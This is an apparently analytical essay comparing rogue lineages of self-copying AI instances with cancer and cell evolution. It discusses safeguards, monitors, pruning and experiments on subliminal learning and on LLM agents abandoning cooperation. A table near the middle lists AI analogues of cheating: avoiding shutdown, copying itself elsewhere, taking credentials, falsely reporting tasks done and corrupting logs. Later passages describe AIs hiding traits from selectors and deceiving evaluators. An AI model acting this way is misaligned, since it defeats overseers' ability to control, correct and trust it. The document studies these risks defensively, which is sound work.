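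Boudry and Friederich warn that domestication, by which they mean human control over reproduction, doesn't guarantee safety. Humans have bred fighting dogs and may well select military AI for lethality. Breeders can also make mistakes about traits they don't understand. Growers developing new potato varieties have often ended up with poisonous ones because breeding reactivated a dormant gene.

Breeders can also select only for traits they can see, and an AI that knew how its operators were choosing might hide the traits they were looking for. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI with a reason to hide its selfishness must already be selfish, so deception can't explain how selection made it that way. That is a good reply to the claim that selection will produce selfish AI, but it is less help against rogue lineages, which could begin with a single instance that went wrong for some other reason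 and hid the fact.

They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems would pose a grave danger if they copied themselves without human supervision and competed for resources. They call this "going feral", like a domestic animal that escapes and chooses its own mates. A rogue lineage is feral in this sense from its first unauthorized copy. Careful breeding makes such a lineage less likely to start, but does not control it afterwards.

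### Safeguards for machines on the Moon

Ellery and Eiben have worked out what it would take to keep real self-copying machines under control. Ellery's group is developing robots that would build more robots from lunar materials. If each made two more per generation, there would be about two million after 13 generations. The two authors consider six safeguards:

- A central factory builds all the robots, so that none of them can reproduce.
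- Earth controls the supply of sodium and chlorine, which are scarce on the Moon and essential for making many parts.
- A central supplier on the Moon controls the tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium, which come from asteroid material near the lunar south pole.
- The robots' neural networks have fixed weights, so the robots can't learn new behavior.
- Robots can receive messages but not send them, so they can't pool their computing power.
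- Error-correcting codes protect the building instructions each time a robot copies them.

An error-correcting code stores extra information that lets a computer repair damage. The simplest kind stores everything three times and takes a majority vote. If each stored bit has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the vote is wrong about three times in a trillion. With five copies, it is wrong about once in 10^17. Better codes achieve the same reliability with less storage. Ellery and Eiben would like an error rate of 10^-15 per bit, compared with the 10^-9 that space systems routinely achieve. Such rates are practical because the error rate falls exponentially as the resources used for error correction grow linearly.

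Another suggested safeguard is a cap on the number of generations, using a protected counter modeled on telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that shorten as cells divide. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, considers such a limit for machines that explore the galaxy, and Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* describes the result as biologically inspired controls that cap replication cycles. Most tumors get past the limit on cell division, so it matters where the counter is kept, because an instance that keeps its own count could lose or change it.

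Ellery and Eiben reject the central factory as impractical, because it gives up the exponential growth that makes self-copying attractive. It would be easy for software, since a single program can quickly start every instance from a master file, and instances can still request as many helpers as their job allows. An AI system could therefore keep the safeguard that the lunar robots would have to do without.

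Even with the other safeguards in place, Ellery and Eiben expect a growing population of robots to diverge. They say their codes can be interpreted as slowing evolution rather than halting it, and they worry that partial control is worse than none because it creates an illusion of control. Copying errors are less of a concern for software, where a fingerprint check makes the chance of missing one practically zero. Their difficulty with the neural networks is more relevant. No two robots are manufactured exactly alike, so each may need its weights adjusted to suit its own circuits, but the ban on learning is meant to prevent such adjustments.

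### Errors outside the file

Yudkowsky conceded that his scheme has a gap, because an error can be passed on without being in the encrypted instructions. He called such errors prions, after the misfolded proteins that make other proteins misfold while the genes stay the same. For example, a robot arm might fail to pick up one carbon atom when it builds another arm. The new arm would lack that atom and so fail in the same way when it builds the next one. The device that copied itself in 999.99999 seconds had a prion of this kind.

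His defense was that a prion is unlikely to make much difference to how fast a device reproduces. That is plausible for a missing atom, but much less so for an AI instance, whose instructions and notes are outside the checked weights. One line of that text can determine how many copies the instance starts. Suppose a mistaken note leads an instance to start two helpers where others start one, and the helpers inherit the note. If one instance in a million has the note at first, about half of all new instances will have it 20 generations later. All of them would pass the fingerprint check because their weights would be perfect.

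In a forum exchange in *The control problem unsolved or unsolvable*, one participant claimed that an AI with the right goals could give its successor enough error codes that its instances would suffer "approximately 0" corruptions before the heat death of the universe. The other replied that error correction can't do this across different levels of a system. The second participant seems to be right about instances that keep notes. A code can confirm that a string of bits hasn't changed, but not that an instance with those bits and a month of its own notes will behave as it did on the first day.

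We need evidence from working systems to know how much instances pass on in this way. An operator can't simply extend the fingerprint check to the notes, because they are supposed to change and there is no approved original to compare them with. Deleting the notes along with the instance, as in Shulman's scheme, would work, but the next instance would have to learn everything again.

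## The case that they can be held down but not abolished

Athena Aktipis and her colleagues describe a body as a cooperative society of cells, and cancer as cheating within it. When a society's rules require its members to make sacrifices, a member that breaks the rules without getting caught has an advantage. On this view, cheats will keep appearing, and a healthy body keeps them rare. If the same is true of AI, a large system will have rogue lineages from time to time and can survive them only by constantly suppressing them. The group writes about cells, so its conclusions may not apply to AI.

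### The rules of the society and how cells break them

Aktipis and colleagues list five kinds of cooperation that every complex body depends on. The table's last column gives a possible equivalent in an AI population.

| Rule | How cancer cells cheat | What an instance might do |
|---|---|---|
| Limit division | Keep dividing without the usual signals | Start more copies than the system allows |
| Die when required | Ignore the signals that trigger apoptosis | Avoid shutdown, or copy itself elsewhere first |
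| Share resources | Draw blood vessels toward themselves and use up nutrients | Take computing power or credentials meant for other instances |
| Do your job | Fail to mature into a working cell type | Report tasks as finished without doing them |
| Maintain the environment | Break down the supporting material between cells | Corrupt the files, logs or tests that other instances rely on |

The match is closest in the first three rows. A cell that neglects its job or its surroundings can put the energy it saves into dividing, so its descendants become more common. An instance that neglects its job gains nothing unless the saving leads to more copies of it, for example because its operators copy whichever instances appear to finish the most work.

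In 2015 the group counted at least seven independent origins of complex multicellular life, in animals, fungi, green plants and several kinds of algae. They found cancer or something like it, and cells that failed to mature properly, in all of these lineages. That is fairly good evidence that cheating comes with complex multicellular life, since cooperation evolved separately several times and never eliminated it. But they counted any growth with abnormal division or maturation, including some that never invade other tissue, so the survey doesn't show that every kind of organism gets lethal cancers. Apparent exceptions have also tended to weaken with more data. As of 2015, more than 380 autopsies of laboratory naked mole rats had found no malignant tumor, but veterinarians published the first cases a year later.

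*Multicellular cooperation and the hallmarks of cancer* (Maley, Boddy and colleagues, 2025) adds a sixth rule to the group's earlier list: cells must stay close together. Cancer cells break this rule when they spread to other organs. An instance would break it by moving to machines where the rest of the system can't inspect it. But cells that stay together can't move away from a cheat next to them, so the body needs ways to detect and remove cheats where they are.

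They also change the first rule from limiting division to controlling it, because a body that only prevented division could not grow or heal. An AI system has the same difficulty. A total ban on copying would be easy to state, but it would remove most of the reason for having many instances.

Maley and colleagues argue that cheating can also weaken a cell. Many of the genes behind cooperation originally helped single cells survive, so a cell that breaks them may lose something it needs. Healthy cells stop dividing when food is short, but cancer cells often carry on, so fasting before chemotherapy can protect healthy cells from drugs that attack dividing ones. A rogue instance that ignored the system's messages to avoid shutdown could be weakened in a similar way, because it would also miss warnings and security updates. But cancer cells can cooperate, for instance by traveling in clusters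 that are better at founding new tumors. Copies of one rogue instance might cooperate more easily, since they would share the same weights and could exchange plans in words.

### Weak cells or selfish cells

Nelson and Masel (2017) argue in *Intercellular competition and the inevitability of multicellular aging* that competition between cells can't weed out every faulty cell forever. They give each cell two characteristics: vigor, which is how well the cell functions in general, and cooperation, which is how much it invests in the body at its own expense. Damage can reduce either. Competition removes cells that have lost vigor, because they grow slowly, but it favors cells that have lost cooperation, because they no longer make that investment. Without competition, these cheats don't spread, but the weak cells accumulate.

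They derive this from Price's equation. For each characteristic, the change in the body's average equals the characteristic's covariance with competitive success, multiplied by the share of cells that compete, plus the effect of new damage. New damage lowers both vigor and cooperation. Competition can offset the loss of vigor, where the covariance is positive, but it reduces cooperation further, because there the covariance is negative.

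Nelson and Masel illustrate the result by simulating a body. They make damage to vigor 100 times as common as damage to cooperation, because only about 1 percent of human genes affect cancer risk. They run the simulation with and without each kind of damage, and with and without competition between cells.

| | Damage to vigor only | Damage to cooperation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No competition | Weak cells take over | A small population of cheats | Weak cells take over |
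| Competition | Healthy cells persist indefinitely | Cheats take over | Healthy cells last longer, then cheats take over |

Real animals fit the pattern to some extent. In the adult nematode worm *C. elegans*, only the cells that produce eggs and sperm still divide, and only those get cancer. In adult fruit flies, cancer doesn't occur in tissues whose cells have stopped dividing. These animals avoid most cancers, but they can't replace worn-out cells in those tissues.

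Many tumor-suppressor genes protect a cell by requiring two damaging events instead of one. In the simulation, this requirement delays the decline but doesn't stop it. Nelson and Masel say their argument shows only that decline is inevitable, not how fast it happens, and defenses might slow it to a negligible rate. Like the arguments about infinite time, the result leaves open whether the decline matters within a given period.

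Michaels and Mahadevan (2022), in *Optimal intercellular competition in senescence and cancer*, solve a similar model exactly to find the level of competition between cells that keeps a body healthiest. That level lies between the extremes, and it falls as cooperating puts a cell at a greater disadvantage. If cooperating brings no disadvantage, cheaters gain nothing and competition can be as strong as we like. When the disadvantage is large enough, any competition does more harm than good.

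Their solution also gives the time until half of the cells have stopped cooperating:

t = ln(2 + a/μ) / (a + μ)

Here a is the cheats' advantage in growth rate over otherwise identical cooperators, and μ is the rate at which cells lose cooperation through damage. In their main example a is 0.0012 and μ is 0.00001, which gives about 4,000 units of time. Making the damage a thousand times rarer extends this only to about 9,700, because the time depends on the logarithm of μ. Making the advantage ten times smaller extends it to about 20,000. A designer with limited resources may therefore do better to reduce the cheats' advantage than to make cheating rarer.

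That comparison is limited because the formula describes averages and treats even a millionth of a cell as able to grow. In a real population, if damage is rare enough, no cheat may exist for a very long time. When μ is exactly zero, the time becomes infinite, and competition removes weak cells forever at no risk, which is the bottom-left result in the table above.

Some evidence from animals also counts against the bind. *Cancer as a disease of old age*, a review from 2020, reports that in flies and mammals healthy cells can eliminate neighbors that carry cancer-promoting mutations, and that strengthening cell competition made flies live longer. The longer lives fit Nelson and Masel's model, in which some competition is better than none. The elimination of mutated cells is harder to reconcile with it, because they define competitive ability so that it always falls as cooperation rises. If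 neighbors can recognize and kill a cheating cell, cheating doesn't always give that cell an advantage. A modeling study, *Extending the Lifespan of Multicellular Organisms via Periodic and Stochastic Intercellular Competition*, finds that alternating periods of competition with periods without it can also extend lifespan. Still, *How and why does aging occur?*, a review from 2025, keeps both routes to decline and holds that natural selection can slow the damage to cells but not stop it.

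### Does pruning AI instances meet the same bind?

An operator can use competition to remove weak members by deleting instances that perform poorly and replacing them with copies of better ones. Suppose a million instances each spend a tenth of their time checking one another's work. Each round, the operator counts finished tasks and gives each instance successors in proportion to its count, and the successors inherit its notes. If the instruction to check is missing from one instance's notes, that instance finishes about 11 percent more tasks than the others. Unless chance wipes out its line early, about half of all instances will have stopped checking after 130 rounds. If checking took only 1 percent of their time, this would take nearly 1,400 rounds.

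If the operator stops pruning, instances whose notes have become muddled will remain and multiply along with the rest. So an operator who copies running instances and scores them on something that cooperation slows down is in much the same position as the body in Nelson and Masel's model.

Either condition could be avoided, though. The operator could include the checking in the score, and instances that skipped it would then have fewer successors. But this works only for cooperation the operator can measure, and cheats would probably prosper by skipping useful work that the operator can't measure.

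 The more thorough remedy is Shulman's scheme of starting every replacement from a saved state.

Nelson and Masel discuss a biological version of this in the thymus, an organ in the chest where immature T cells multiply. These cells accumulate damage faster than the bone marrow stem cells that replenish them, so competition in the thymus removes the cells with the longest history of damage, which tend to be both weak and prone to cancer. Weakness and cancer risk therefore fall together as long as undamaged cells keep arriving. In an animal the supply eventually stops because the stem cells wear out too, but a file that nobody rewrites doesn't wear out.

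Their argument depends on damage never falling to zero. They reject the possibility of perfect repair because the repair machinery can itself be damaged. Cells can't avoid this problem, since each one carries its own machinery. Fingerprint checks solve it for an AI's weights but not for its notes, so it still applies to whatever instances learn and pass on.

An operator who wants to keep that learning must make new saved states from instances that have worked for a while. The closest biological parallel is reproduction. Nelson and Masel explain that animal lineages outlast animals because every new body starts from a single cell. Selection at the single-cell stage removes cells that function badly, and selection among whole animals removes failures of cooperation. An operator could likewise test a proposed saved state alone, then run many copies together, since some failures of cooperation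 would appear only in a group.

### What suppression costs

Stronger defenses can harm the body they protect. In 2002 Tyner and colleagues described mice with a mutation that made p53 overactive. The mice had fewer tumors than their normal littermates, but they aged early and died sooner, with brittle bones and shrunken organs.

Later work showed that the harm done by the defense depends on how it is controlled. García-Cao and colleagues, also in 2002, gave mice extra copies of the normal p53 gene with its usual controls. These mice resisted tumors and aged normally. In 2007 Matheu and colleagues found that mice with extra copies of both p53 and Arf, a gene that helps activate it, resisted cancer and lived longer than ordinary mice. Probably the harm comes from a defense that acts when nothing is wrong, and a stronger response to real damage can do very little harm.

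For an AI system, the equivalent harm would be false alarms. If a monitor wrongly stops one healthy instance in a thousand every hour, a system of a million instances loses 24,000 a day. That loss may be too high if rogue lineages appear once a year, but it may be worth accepting if a single lineage could destroy the system.

A defense can reduce false alarms by combining more information, but this can also create a single point of failure. In 80,000 Hours' podcast interview *Athena Aktipis on why cancer is actually one of the fundamental phenomena*, Aktipis offers one potential explanation for why so much of a cell's defense depends on one gene, TP53. A cell that divides and moves may be cancerous or may be healing a wound. To tell which, the cell has to combine many signals, and a single fault where they come together can disable the response. If she is right, designers face a trade-off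 between many independent checks that each use little information and one check that uses more but creates a common-cause failure if it breaks.

Limits on cell division also have drawbacks. Telomeres cap the number of times a body cell can divide, which reduces the opportunity for cancer but leaves the body with more worn-out cells. Nelson and Masel add that any such limit creates a new way to cheat, because a cell that repairs its telomeres gains an advantage over the others. In the interview, Aktipis says that large, long-lived animals such as elephants put more into maintaining their bodies than small, short-lived ones.

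Tolerating a tumor may sometimes be the best course. Aktipis describes adaptive therapy, which the cancer researcher Robert Gatenby developed for advanced tumors that probably already contain drug-resistant cells. A high dose kills the sensitive cells and leaves the resistant ones without competitors. Under adaptive therapy, doctors shrink the tumor, stop treatment, and treat again only when it grows. Resistance usually takes energy, so the sensitive cells outgrow the resistant ones during the breaks. Aktipis calls the early trials very promising.

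This strategy probably transfers badly to AI. It works because resistance is a burden when the drug is absent, whereas an instance that has learned to evade a monitor may lose nothing by keeping the knowledge. An operator who controls the machines can also stop every copy at once, which no cancer drug can do. Tolerating a rogue lineage would make more sense if it had reached machines the operator couldn't shut down.

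### Farms that rewrite their own principles

In *Interactive Alignment* (2026), the economist Sylvain Chassang tests a form of mutual policing with AI agents. Chassang sets up 100 farms, half growing barley and half hops, each run by an instance of OpenAI's gpt-6-luna. A farm needs a partner with the other crop to make beer, and then chooses how much beer to send to humans and how much to invest in expansion. Sending beer to humans represents cooperation, because it slows the farm's growth and brings it nothing in return.

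Every farm has a constitution, a short list of principles in plain English that is also its only memory. Each of the 100 rounds goes as follows:

1. The farm picks one of two seeds. Yields differ by seed, and the farm can record what it learns about them in its constitution.
2. The simulation pairs barley farms with hops farms at random. Each sees the other's constitution and accepts or refuses the trade.
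3. Farms that traded divide their beer between humans and expansion.
4. With a probability of 25 percent, the model rewrites one of the farm's principles from scratch, looking only at that round's events. Every farm then revises its whole list, which can hold up to ten principles of 50 words each.
5. The simulation closes 40 farms and opens 40 new ones. Farms that invested more in expansion are more likely to win them, and a new farm inherits its owner's constitution.

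Chassang compared four starting constitutions and ran each one ten times. Altruists return at least half of their beer to humans and trade with anybody. Enforcers return the same share but refuse partners who don't commit to returning at least 40 percent. Norm enforcers also refuse partners who aren't selective about their own partners. Pragmatic norm enforcers relax these rules when sharing becomes rare. They give 30 percent instead of 50 when a partner makes no commitment to share. If the average share in the last round was below 40 percent, they require only that a partner return something.

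| Starting constitution | Share of beer sent to humans | Beer sent to humans | Total beer | Successful trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruist | 14% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Enforcer | 22% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
| Norm enforcer | 27% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |
| Pragmatic norm enforcer | 33% | 4,334 | 13,162 | 77% |

Sharing declined in all four groups. The altruists' sharing collapsed quickly, and the enforcers' declined steadily until it was about as low. The norm enforcers' sharing lasted longer but then fell more steeply, once selfish farms had become established. Over the last 20 rounds, farms from these three groups sent only about 6 percent of their beer to humans. The pragmatic farms shared more than the enforcers and norm enforcers throughout.

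The decline was mostly gradual. Commitments to humans weakened or gained conditions, and notes about growth and seed yields displaced them. Farms kept refusing trades after they had mostly stopped sharing, so the policing outlasted the sharing it was meant to protect.

Policing also reduced production. Norm enforcers made 23 percent less beer than altruists because so many trades failed. They sent humans a larger share of their beer than simple enforcers did, but hardly any more in total.

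Chassang's mathematical version shows why simple enforcement fails. If farms check only whether their partners share, a farm that shares but trades with anyone loses nothing, so enforcement can fade and selfish farms can then move in. Adding a rule that partners must enforce creates the same problem one level up, because nobody checks whether farms enforce the new rule. Norm enforcement solves this by making any weakening of the norm a reason to refuse trade. A few selfish farms then have almost nobody to trade with and die out.

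If norm enforcers give away half their beer and refuse all selfish partners, selfish farms grow faster once they make up more than a third of the population. Repeated chance mutations will eventually push them past that point, and returning to norm enforcement is much harder. Chassang's formula implies that with ten farms, and very rare mutations that are equally likely in both directions, the population would consist of norm enforcers about 0.2 percent of the time in the long run.

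In the mathematical version, pragmatic farms stop sharing altogether when they lose their majority, so selfish farms never outgrow them. Under the same assumptions about mutation, the population is entirely pragmatic at least half the time. But the pragmatic farms survive by suspending the sharing that the norm exists to protect. Similarly, AI instances that stopped policing unauthorized copies whenever those copies became common would be a weak defense against a rogue lineage that had already spread.

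The results held up fairly well with other models. Ten runs with the open model Qwen3-8B produced the same ranking. Chassang also did single runs with gpt-5-mini, using two methods of choosing which principle to rewrite. Pragmatic farms again shared the most and altruists the least. With one of the two methods, simple enforcers shared more than norm enforcers, so the order of those two is less certain.

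Several features of the simulation's design make decline likely. Farms can't use the beer they send to humans to expand, so selection against sharing is built in. New farms inherit a constitution that has already changed, and nobody restores the original. Chassang notes that the agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have passed on ideas, not full copies of themselves. Closing 40 percent of farms each round and rewriting principles so often sped up evolution to make the simulation cheaper, so the number of rounds before collapse is a poor guide to how long a real system would last.

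The model also favors the enforcers by assuming they can read a partner's constitution, which Chassang names as its main strong assumption. A farm that stated good principles and ignored them would be much harder to exclude. Enforcement also requires farms to depend on one another, and Chassang accepts that it can't work if production becomes heavily concentrated.

No authority governs the farms, and they can punish one another only by refusing to trade. An operator who could delete a selfish farm, or restart it with its original constitution, would have far stronger tools. The simulation is therefore better evidence about populations that must police themselves than about a singleton that controls how its instances start.

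## Do copies differ in ways their own copies inherit?

The pessimists and the optimists disagree about how much heritable variation (differences that copies pass on to their own copies) an AI population would have. The cells of a healthy body have a surprising amount.

### Mutations in healthy tissue

A mutation in a single cell is hard to detect because a tissue sample usually mixes many cells with different mutations. Cagan, Baez-Ortega and colleagues (2022), in *Somatic mutation rates scale with lifespan across mammals*, avoided this problem by studying intestinal crypts, tiny pockets in the lining of the gut. All the cells in a crypt descend from one stem cell, so they share the mutations that stem cell had. The team analyzed the genomes of 208 crypts from 56 individuals of 16 species, and divided the number of mutations in each crypt by the individual's age.

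Human crypts gained about 47 single-letter changes a year and mouse crypts about 796, but mice live much shorter lives, so the totals end up similar. By the age at which 80 percent of a species' adults have died, a crypt has roughly 1,800 to 5,400 changes per genome, even though the species differ about 30-fold in lifespan and 40,000-fold in body mass. The average is about 3,200, or roughly one letter in two million, and only about 31 of those changes are in protein-coding parts of the genome. Other tissues may not follow this pattern. *The Evolutionary Interplay of Somatic and Germline Mutation Rates* reports that human blood stem cells end life with many more mutations than mouse blood stem cells.

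Cells can gain mutations without dividing. *Somatic mutations and genome mosaicism in aging and disease* reports about 17 mutations a year in neurons, which do not divide, compared with 51 in colon crypts and 2.5 in sperm. Many of a body's mutations arise between divisions, but the optimists about AI concentrate on copying errors. In an AI system, the nearest equivalent to a mutation between divisions is an instance changing its notes while it works.

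Most mutations make no difference to the cell. To find the ones that do, researchers divide the number of mutations that alter a protein by the number in the same genes that leave it unchanged, correcting for how often each kind arises by chance. The ratio is 1 if altering the protein neither helps nor harms the cell. A ratio well above 1 means that cells with the altered protein have multiplied faster than their neighbors. Mutations with this effect are called driver mutations.

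Martincorena, Roshan and colleagues (2015), in *High burden and pervasive positive selection of somatic mutations*, looked for driver mutations in 234 small samples of normal eyelid skin from four people aged 55 to 73. They sequenced 74 cancer genes in each sample about 500 times over, enough to find mutations present in as few as 1 percent of the cells. Six genes showed clear selection. Between 18 and 32 percent of the cells carried a driver mutation, with about 140 drivers per square centimeter, yet the skin was working normally.

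Eyelids get a lot of sun and might have been a special case, so Martincorena, Fowler and colleagues (2018), in *Somatic mutant clones colonize the human esophagus with age*, studied 844 esophagus samples from nine organ donors aged 20 to 75. Esophagus cells had about a tenth as many mutations as skin cells, but selection was stronger, and 14 genes showed evidence of it. One of these genes, NOTCH1, was mutated in 1 to 6 percent of cells in the three donors under 40 and in roughly 30 to 80 percent of cells in five of the six older donors. The tissue with fewer mutations had more spreading lineages, which fits Michaels and Mahadevan's calculation that reducing the cheats' advantage gains more time than making cheating rarer.

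A larger study by Lawson and colleagues (2025), *Somatic mutation and selection at population scale*, supports the same conclusion. They sequenced mouth-lining samples from 1,042 people and found 46 genes under selection and more than 62,000 driver mutations. They also found selection against mutations in genes a cell can't do without.

In *Homeostasis limits keratinocyte evolution*, Schenck, Kim and colleagues (2022) simulated a patch of skin and concluded that many mutations probably give their cells no advantage, and are found in large clones simply because they arose early in life. This is a good objection to treating a large clone as proof of selection. It weakens the evidence from the ratio less, because mutations that leave the protein unchanged are just as likely to arise early.

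A lineage can also spread without becoming dangerous. NOTCH1 mutations are more common in the healthy esophagus of older people than in esophageal squamous cancers, only about 10 percent of which carry them. *Notch1 mutations drive clonal expansion in normal esophageal epithelium* reports that these mutations impair tumor growth. In *Somatic mutation and clonal expansions in human tissues* (2019), Martincorena suggests that doctors might one day help the more benign clones crowd out the riskier ones. Some lineages in an AI population could likewise spread without doing harm, such as one with a better way of organizing its notes.

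### Blood in old age

In blood, a spreading lineage can go unnoticed for a long time. In *Clonal dynamics of haematopoiesis across the human lifespan*, Mitchell, Spencer Chapman and colleagues (2022) took blood-forming cells from ten people aged from birth to 81, grew each cell into a colony, and sequenced 3,579 of these colonies. Each stem cell gains about 17 mutations a year, and cells that share mutations share an ancestor, so the team could draw a family tree of each person's cells.

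In adults under 65, 20,000 to 200,000 stem cells contributed about equally to the blood. In each person over 75, 12 to 18 lineages produced 30 to 60 percent of it. Most of these lineages had started to expand before the person turned 40. Only 22 percent had a known driver mutation, although the analysis suggested that many drivers are still unknown.

Steady growth can produce this apparently sudden change. Suppose one stem cell among 100,000 gains an advantage at age 10, and its line grows by 15 percent a year. It would make up 1 percent of the stem cells at about age 59 and 10 percent at about 76. Mitchell and colleagues reproduced the abrupt loss of diversity in simulations where the number of stem cells and the rate of new driver mutations stayed constant throughout life. An operator who watched only for lines with a noticeable share of all instances would similarly miss a slow-growing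 line for most of its history.

In *Developmental hematopoietic stem cell variation explains clonal hematopoiesis later in life*, Kreger, Mooney and colleagues (2024) argue instead that stem cells already differ before birth, and that weak selection on those differences is enough to produce dominant lineages decades later. Their evidence comes from identical twins who shared a blood supply in the womb. If they are right, the population was never uniform. For AI, that would resemble Bostrom's colonizers, a few of whom had the dangerous trait from the start.

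### Why most mutations are lost

These clones have spread even though staged tissues, like the one Pepper and colleagues simulated, discard most mutations along with the cells that carry them. John Cairns pointed out this protection in 1975 for tissues such as the lining of the gut.

Martin Nowak, Franziska Michor and Yoh Iwasa worked out the effect in *The linear process of somatic evolution* (2003). They imagined a row of N cells with the stem cell at one end. Whenever a cell divides, its daughter takes the next place along, everything beyond it shifts by one, and the last cell drops off. Faster cells divide more often, but only the stem cell can have descendants in the row forever. A mutant that arises at a random place therefore takes over the row with a probability of 1/N, however fast it divides. In a well-mixed population where any cell can replace any other, the probability is

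(1 − 1/r) / (1 − 1/r^N)

where r is the mutant's growth rate relative to its neighbors. With 100 cells and a 10 percent advantage, this comes to about 9 percent, compared with 1 percent in the row.

A tissue's layout also reduces the number of divisions between the first cell and the last. A stem cell making a million finished cells one at a time would have to divide a million times. If each daughter that leaves the stem cell goes through ten rounds of doubling, the stem cell needs to divide fewer than a thousand times. Imre Derényi and Gergely Szöllősi showed in 2017 that a tissue with enough levels, where the cells at each level divide more slowly than the cells they supply, can keep the number of divisions along a lineage almost as low as in a tissue that never renews itself.

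But Martincorena and colleagues think some driver mutations in the esophagus may get around the layout by making cells less likely to mature and more likely to divide. The layout also can't remove a mutation from the stem cells, and such mutations show up in the blood of older people.

Shulman's scheme of fresh copies from a saved state is a stricter version of this layout, because every instance is one copying step from the original. The advantage disappears if instances pass on their notes. Suppose each instance summarizes its notes in the evening for a successor that starts the next morning. After a year, the weights are still one step from the original file, but the notes have been rewritten 365 times. If each rewrite has a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a particular rule, the rule has about a 31 percent chance of being lost by then.

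### How instances come to differ

Two instances with identical weights can behave differently for several reasons, and it matters a lot which differences their copies inherit.

| What differs | Does it change the weights? | Does it reach the next copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance, because the software usually picks each word partly at random | No | Only if the instance writes something down as a result |
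| Context, meaning its instructions and everything it has read and written so far | No | Yes, if the operator copies it in the middle of a task or it writes the instructions for its helpers. No, if the next copy starts from the saved state with standard instructions |
| Memory files | No | Yes, for every later instance that reads them |
| Messages | No | They reach instances that are already running, and later copies if a recipient records them |
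| Shared work, such as code and documents | No | Yes, for every instance that uses it |
| Further training | Yes | Yes, for every copy of the new weights |

A cell can get a mutation only from its parent or through its own damage, but an instance can also pick up a bad rule from a message sent by an unrelated instance. An operator who traced only which instance started which would then underestimate how far the rule had spread. The lineage would have to include everything that had taken up the rule.

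If an operator uses further training to make one new model from the whole population's work and restarts every instance from it, all the instances have the same weights. Any fault the training introduced is then a common-cause failure, and selection among instances has no differences in weights to act on. If separate teams train their own versions, the result is several lines with different weights, and exact copying preserves those differences. The team that chooses which instances' work to train on also chooses whose behavior the next model inherits, even if those instances no longer exist.

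### Traits that pass through clean-looking data

Operators who remove anything suspicious from their training data may still pass a trait from one copy to another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They filtered out anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked for its favorite animal, the second copy named the owl more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before the training. Lists from a model without the instruction had no such effect.

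They then used a teacher (the model that produces the training data) that had begun to give harmful answers after training on insecure computer code. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its lists. Students trained on the remaining lists gave harmful answers to almost 10 percent of a set of open-ended questions, while the original model gave none.

The effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student had started from different models. A short calculation shows why the shared starting point matters. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the shared starting weights by a small change Δ, and let J be the table of how much each output shifts when each weight shifts. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between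 this step and the teacher's change is

Δ · (JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|²

which can't be negative. The student's step therefore never points away from the teacher's change, whatever the training examples are about. If the two had started from different weights, the student would have no reason to move in that direction.

This is a concern for a large population of instances, because they all share the same starting weights by design. Fingerprint checks don't help, because the operator deliberately approves the new weights. But the preference did not pass on when Cloud and colleagues put the lists in a model's context instead of training the model on them. Messages between running instances can still carry a bad rule that is written out, but apparently not a hidden trait of this kind.

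The transfer also seems fairly fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Simon Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written different things. Masking those places mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rewording the prompts usually did too. An operator could therefore have one model paraphrase another's work before training on it. Paraphrasing shouldn't be the only safeguard, because the experiments tested particular traits and provide little evidence about a trait that an AI was trying to pass on.

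### Changes that an AI designs

The differences so far have been accidental. An AI that helps build its successor can also change it on purpose, which no cell can do. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) models this by replacing random mutation with a branching tree of programs. Each program designs its successors, no program recurs, and humans decide how much computing power each program's successors get.

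A random mutation usually changes one letter of DNA, but a successor designed by its parent AI may have little in common with that parent after one generation. It could gain in one step an ability that cells would need many mutations to acquire. It could also be safer than its parent, if the parent shares the system's goals and finds a fault to remove.

Present success becomes a poor guide to a line's future. Harris measures a line by its lineage exponent, the average factor by which it multiplies per generation in the long run. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. Suppose program A leaves three successors and each of its descendants leaves one, while program B and each of its descendants leave two. After one generation, A's line is ahead three to two. After ten generations, A's line still has three members and B's has 1,024.

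In this model, fitness (the computing power humans give a program's successors) need not rise without further assumptions, because a program can keep designing worse successors. It does rise if every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a locked copy, which makes only exact copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, almost the whole population ends up close to the highest fitness of any reachable program. Exact copying, which the optimists count on to stop evolution, makes selection effective here because it keeps improvements from being lost.

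Selection favors the traits that the humans reward. In one version of the model, a program gets resources both for real ability and for deceiving its evaluators. If these two effects add together and the traits evolve independently, the population ends up with as much of each trait as it can reach. Harris suggests basing rewards on how well programs do on objective tasks instead of on human judgments. This would remove the reward for fooling people, but programs could still be rewarded for exploiting flaws in the tasks.

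The model leaves out communication between AIs, combining code from different lines, and programs responding to what the others are doing. Any of these could matter a lot in practice. The model is about AIs that design new AIs, so it doesn't apply to a system that only starts instances from a file its operators wrote. It starts to apply to a large AI system when instances help to make the next saved state.

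### What an operator could measure

Whether a fault can spread in a particular system depends mainly on two numbers. One is w, how many successors an instance with the fault has relative to an ordinary instance. The other is h, the fraction of those successors that have the fault too. While the fault is rare, its share of the population changes by a factor of about w × h in each generation, so it grows only if

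w × h > 1

A fault that doubles a copy's number of successors will spread if more than half of them inherit it. A fault that increases the number by 10 percent will spread only if more than about 91 percent inherit it. With clean restarts and no shared notes, the fraction that inherits the fault, h, is zero.

An operator can measure h, the fraction of a faulty instance's successors that inherit the fault, by experiment. Real faults may be too rare to study, so the operator would plant one in some test instances, such as a note that raises the number of helpers an instance may start, and leave other instances unchanged. Both groups would then do ordinary work and produce successors in the system's usual way, including its memory files, messages and handoffs. The operator would get h by checking how many of the faulty group's successors have the fault, and w by comparing how many successors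 each group produced. If the fault also spreads through messages, instances that pick it up that way must be counted as successors.

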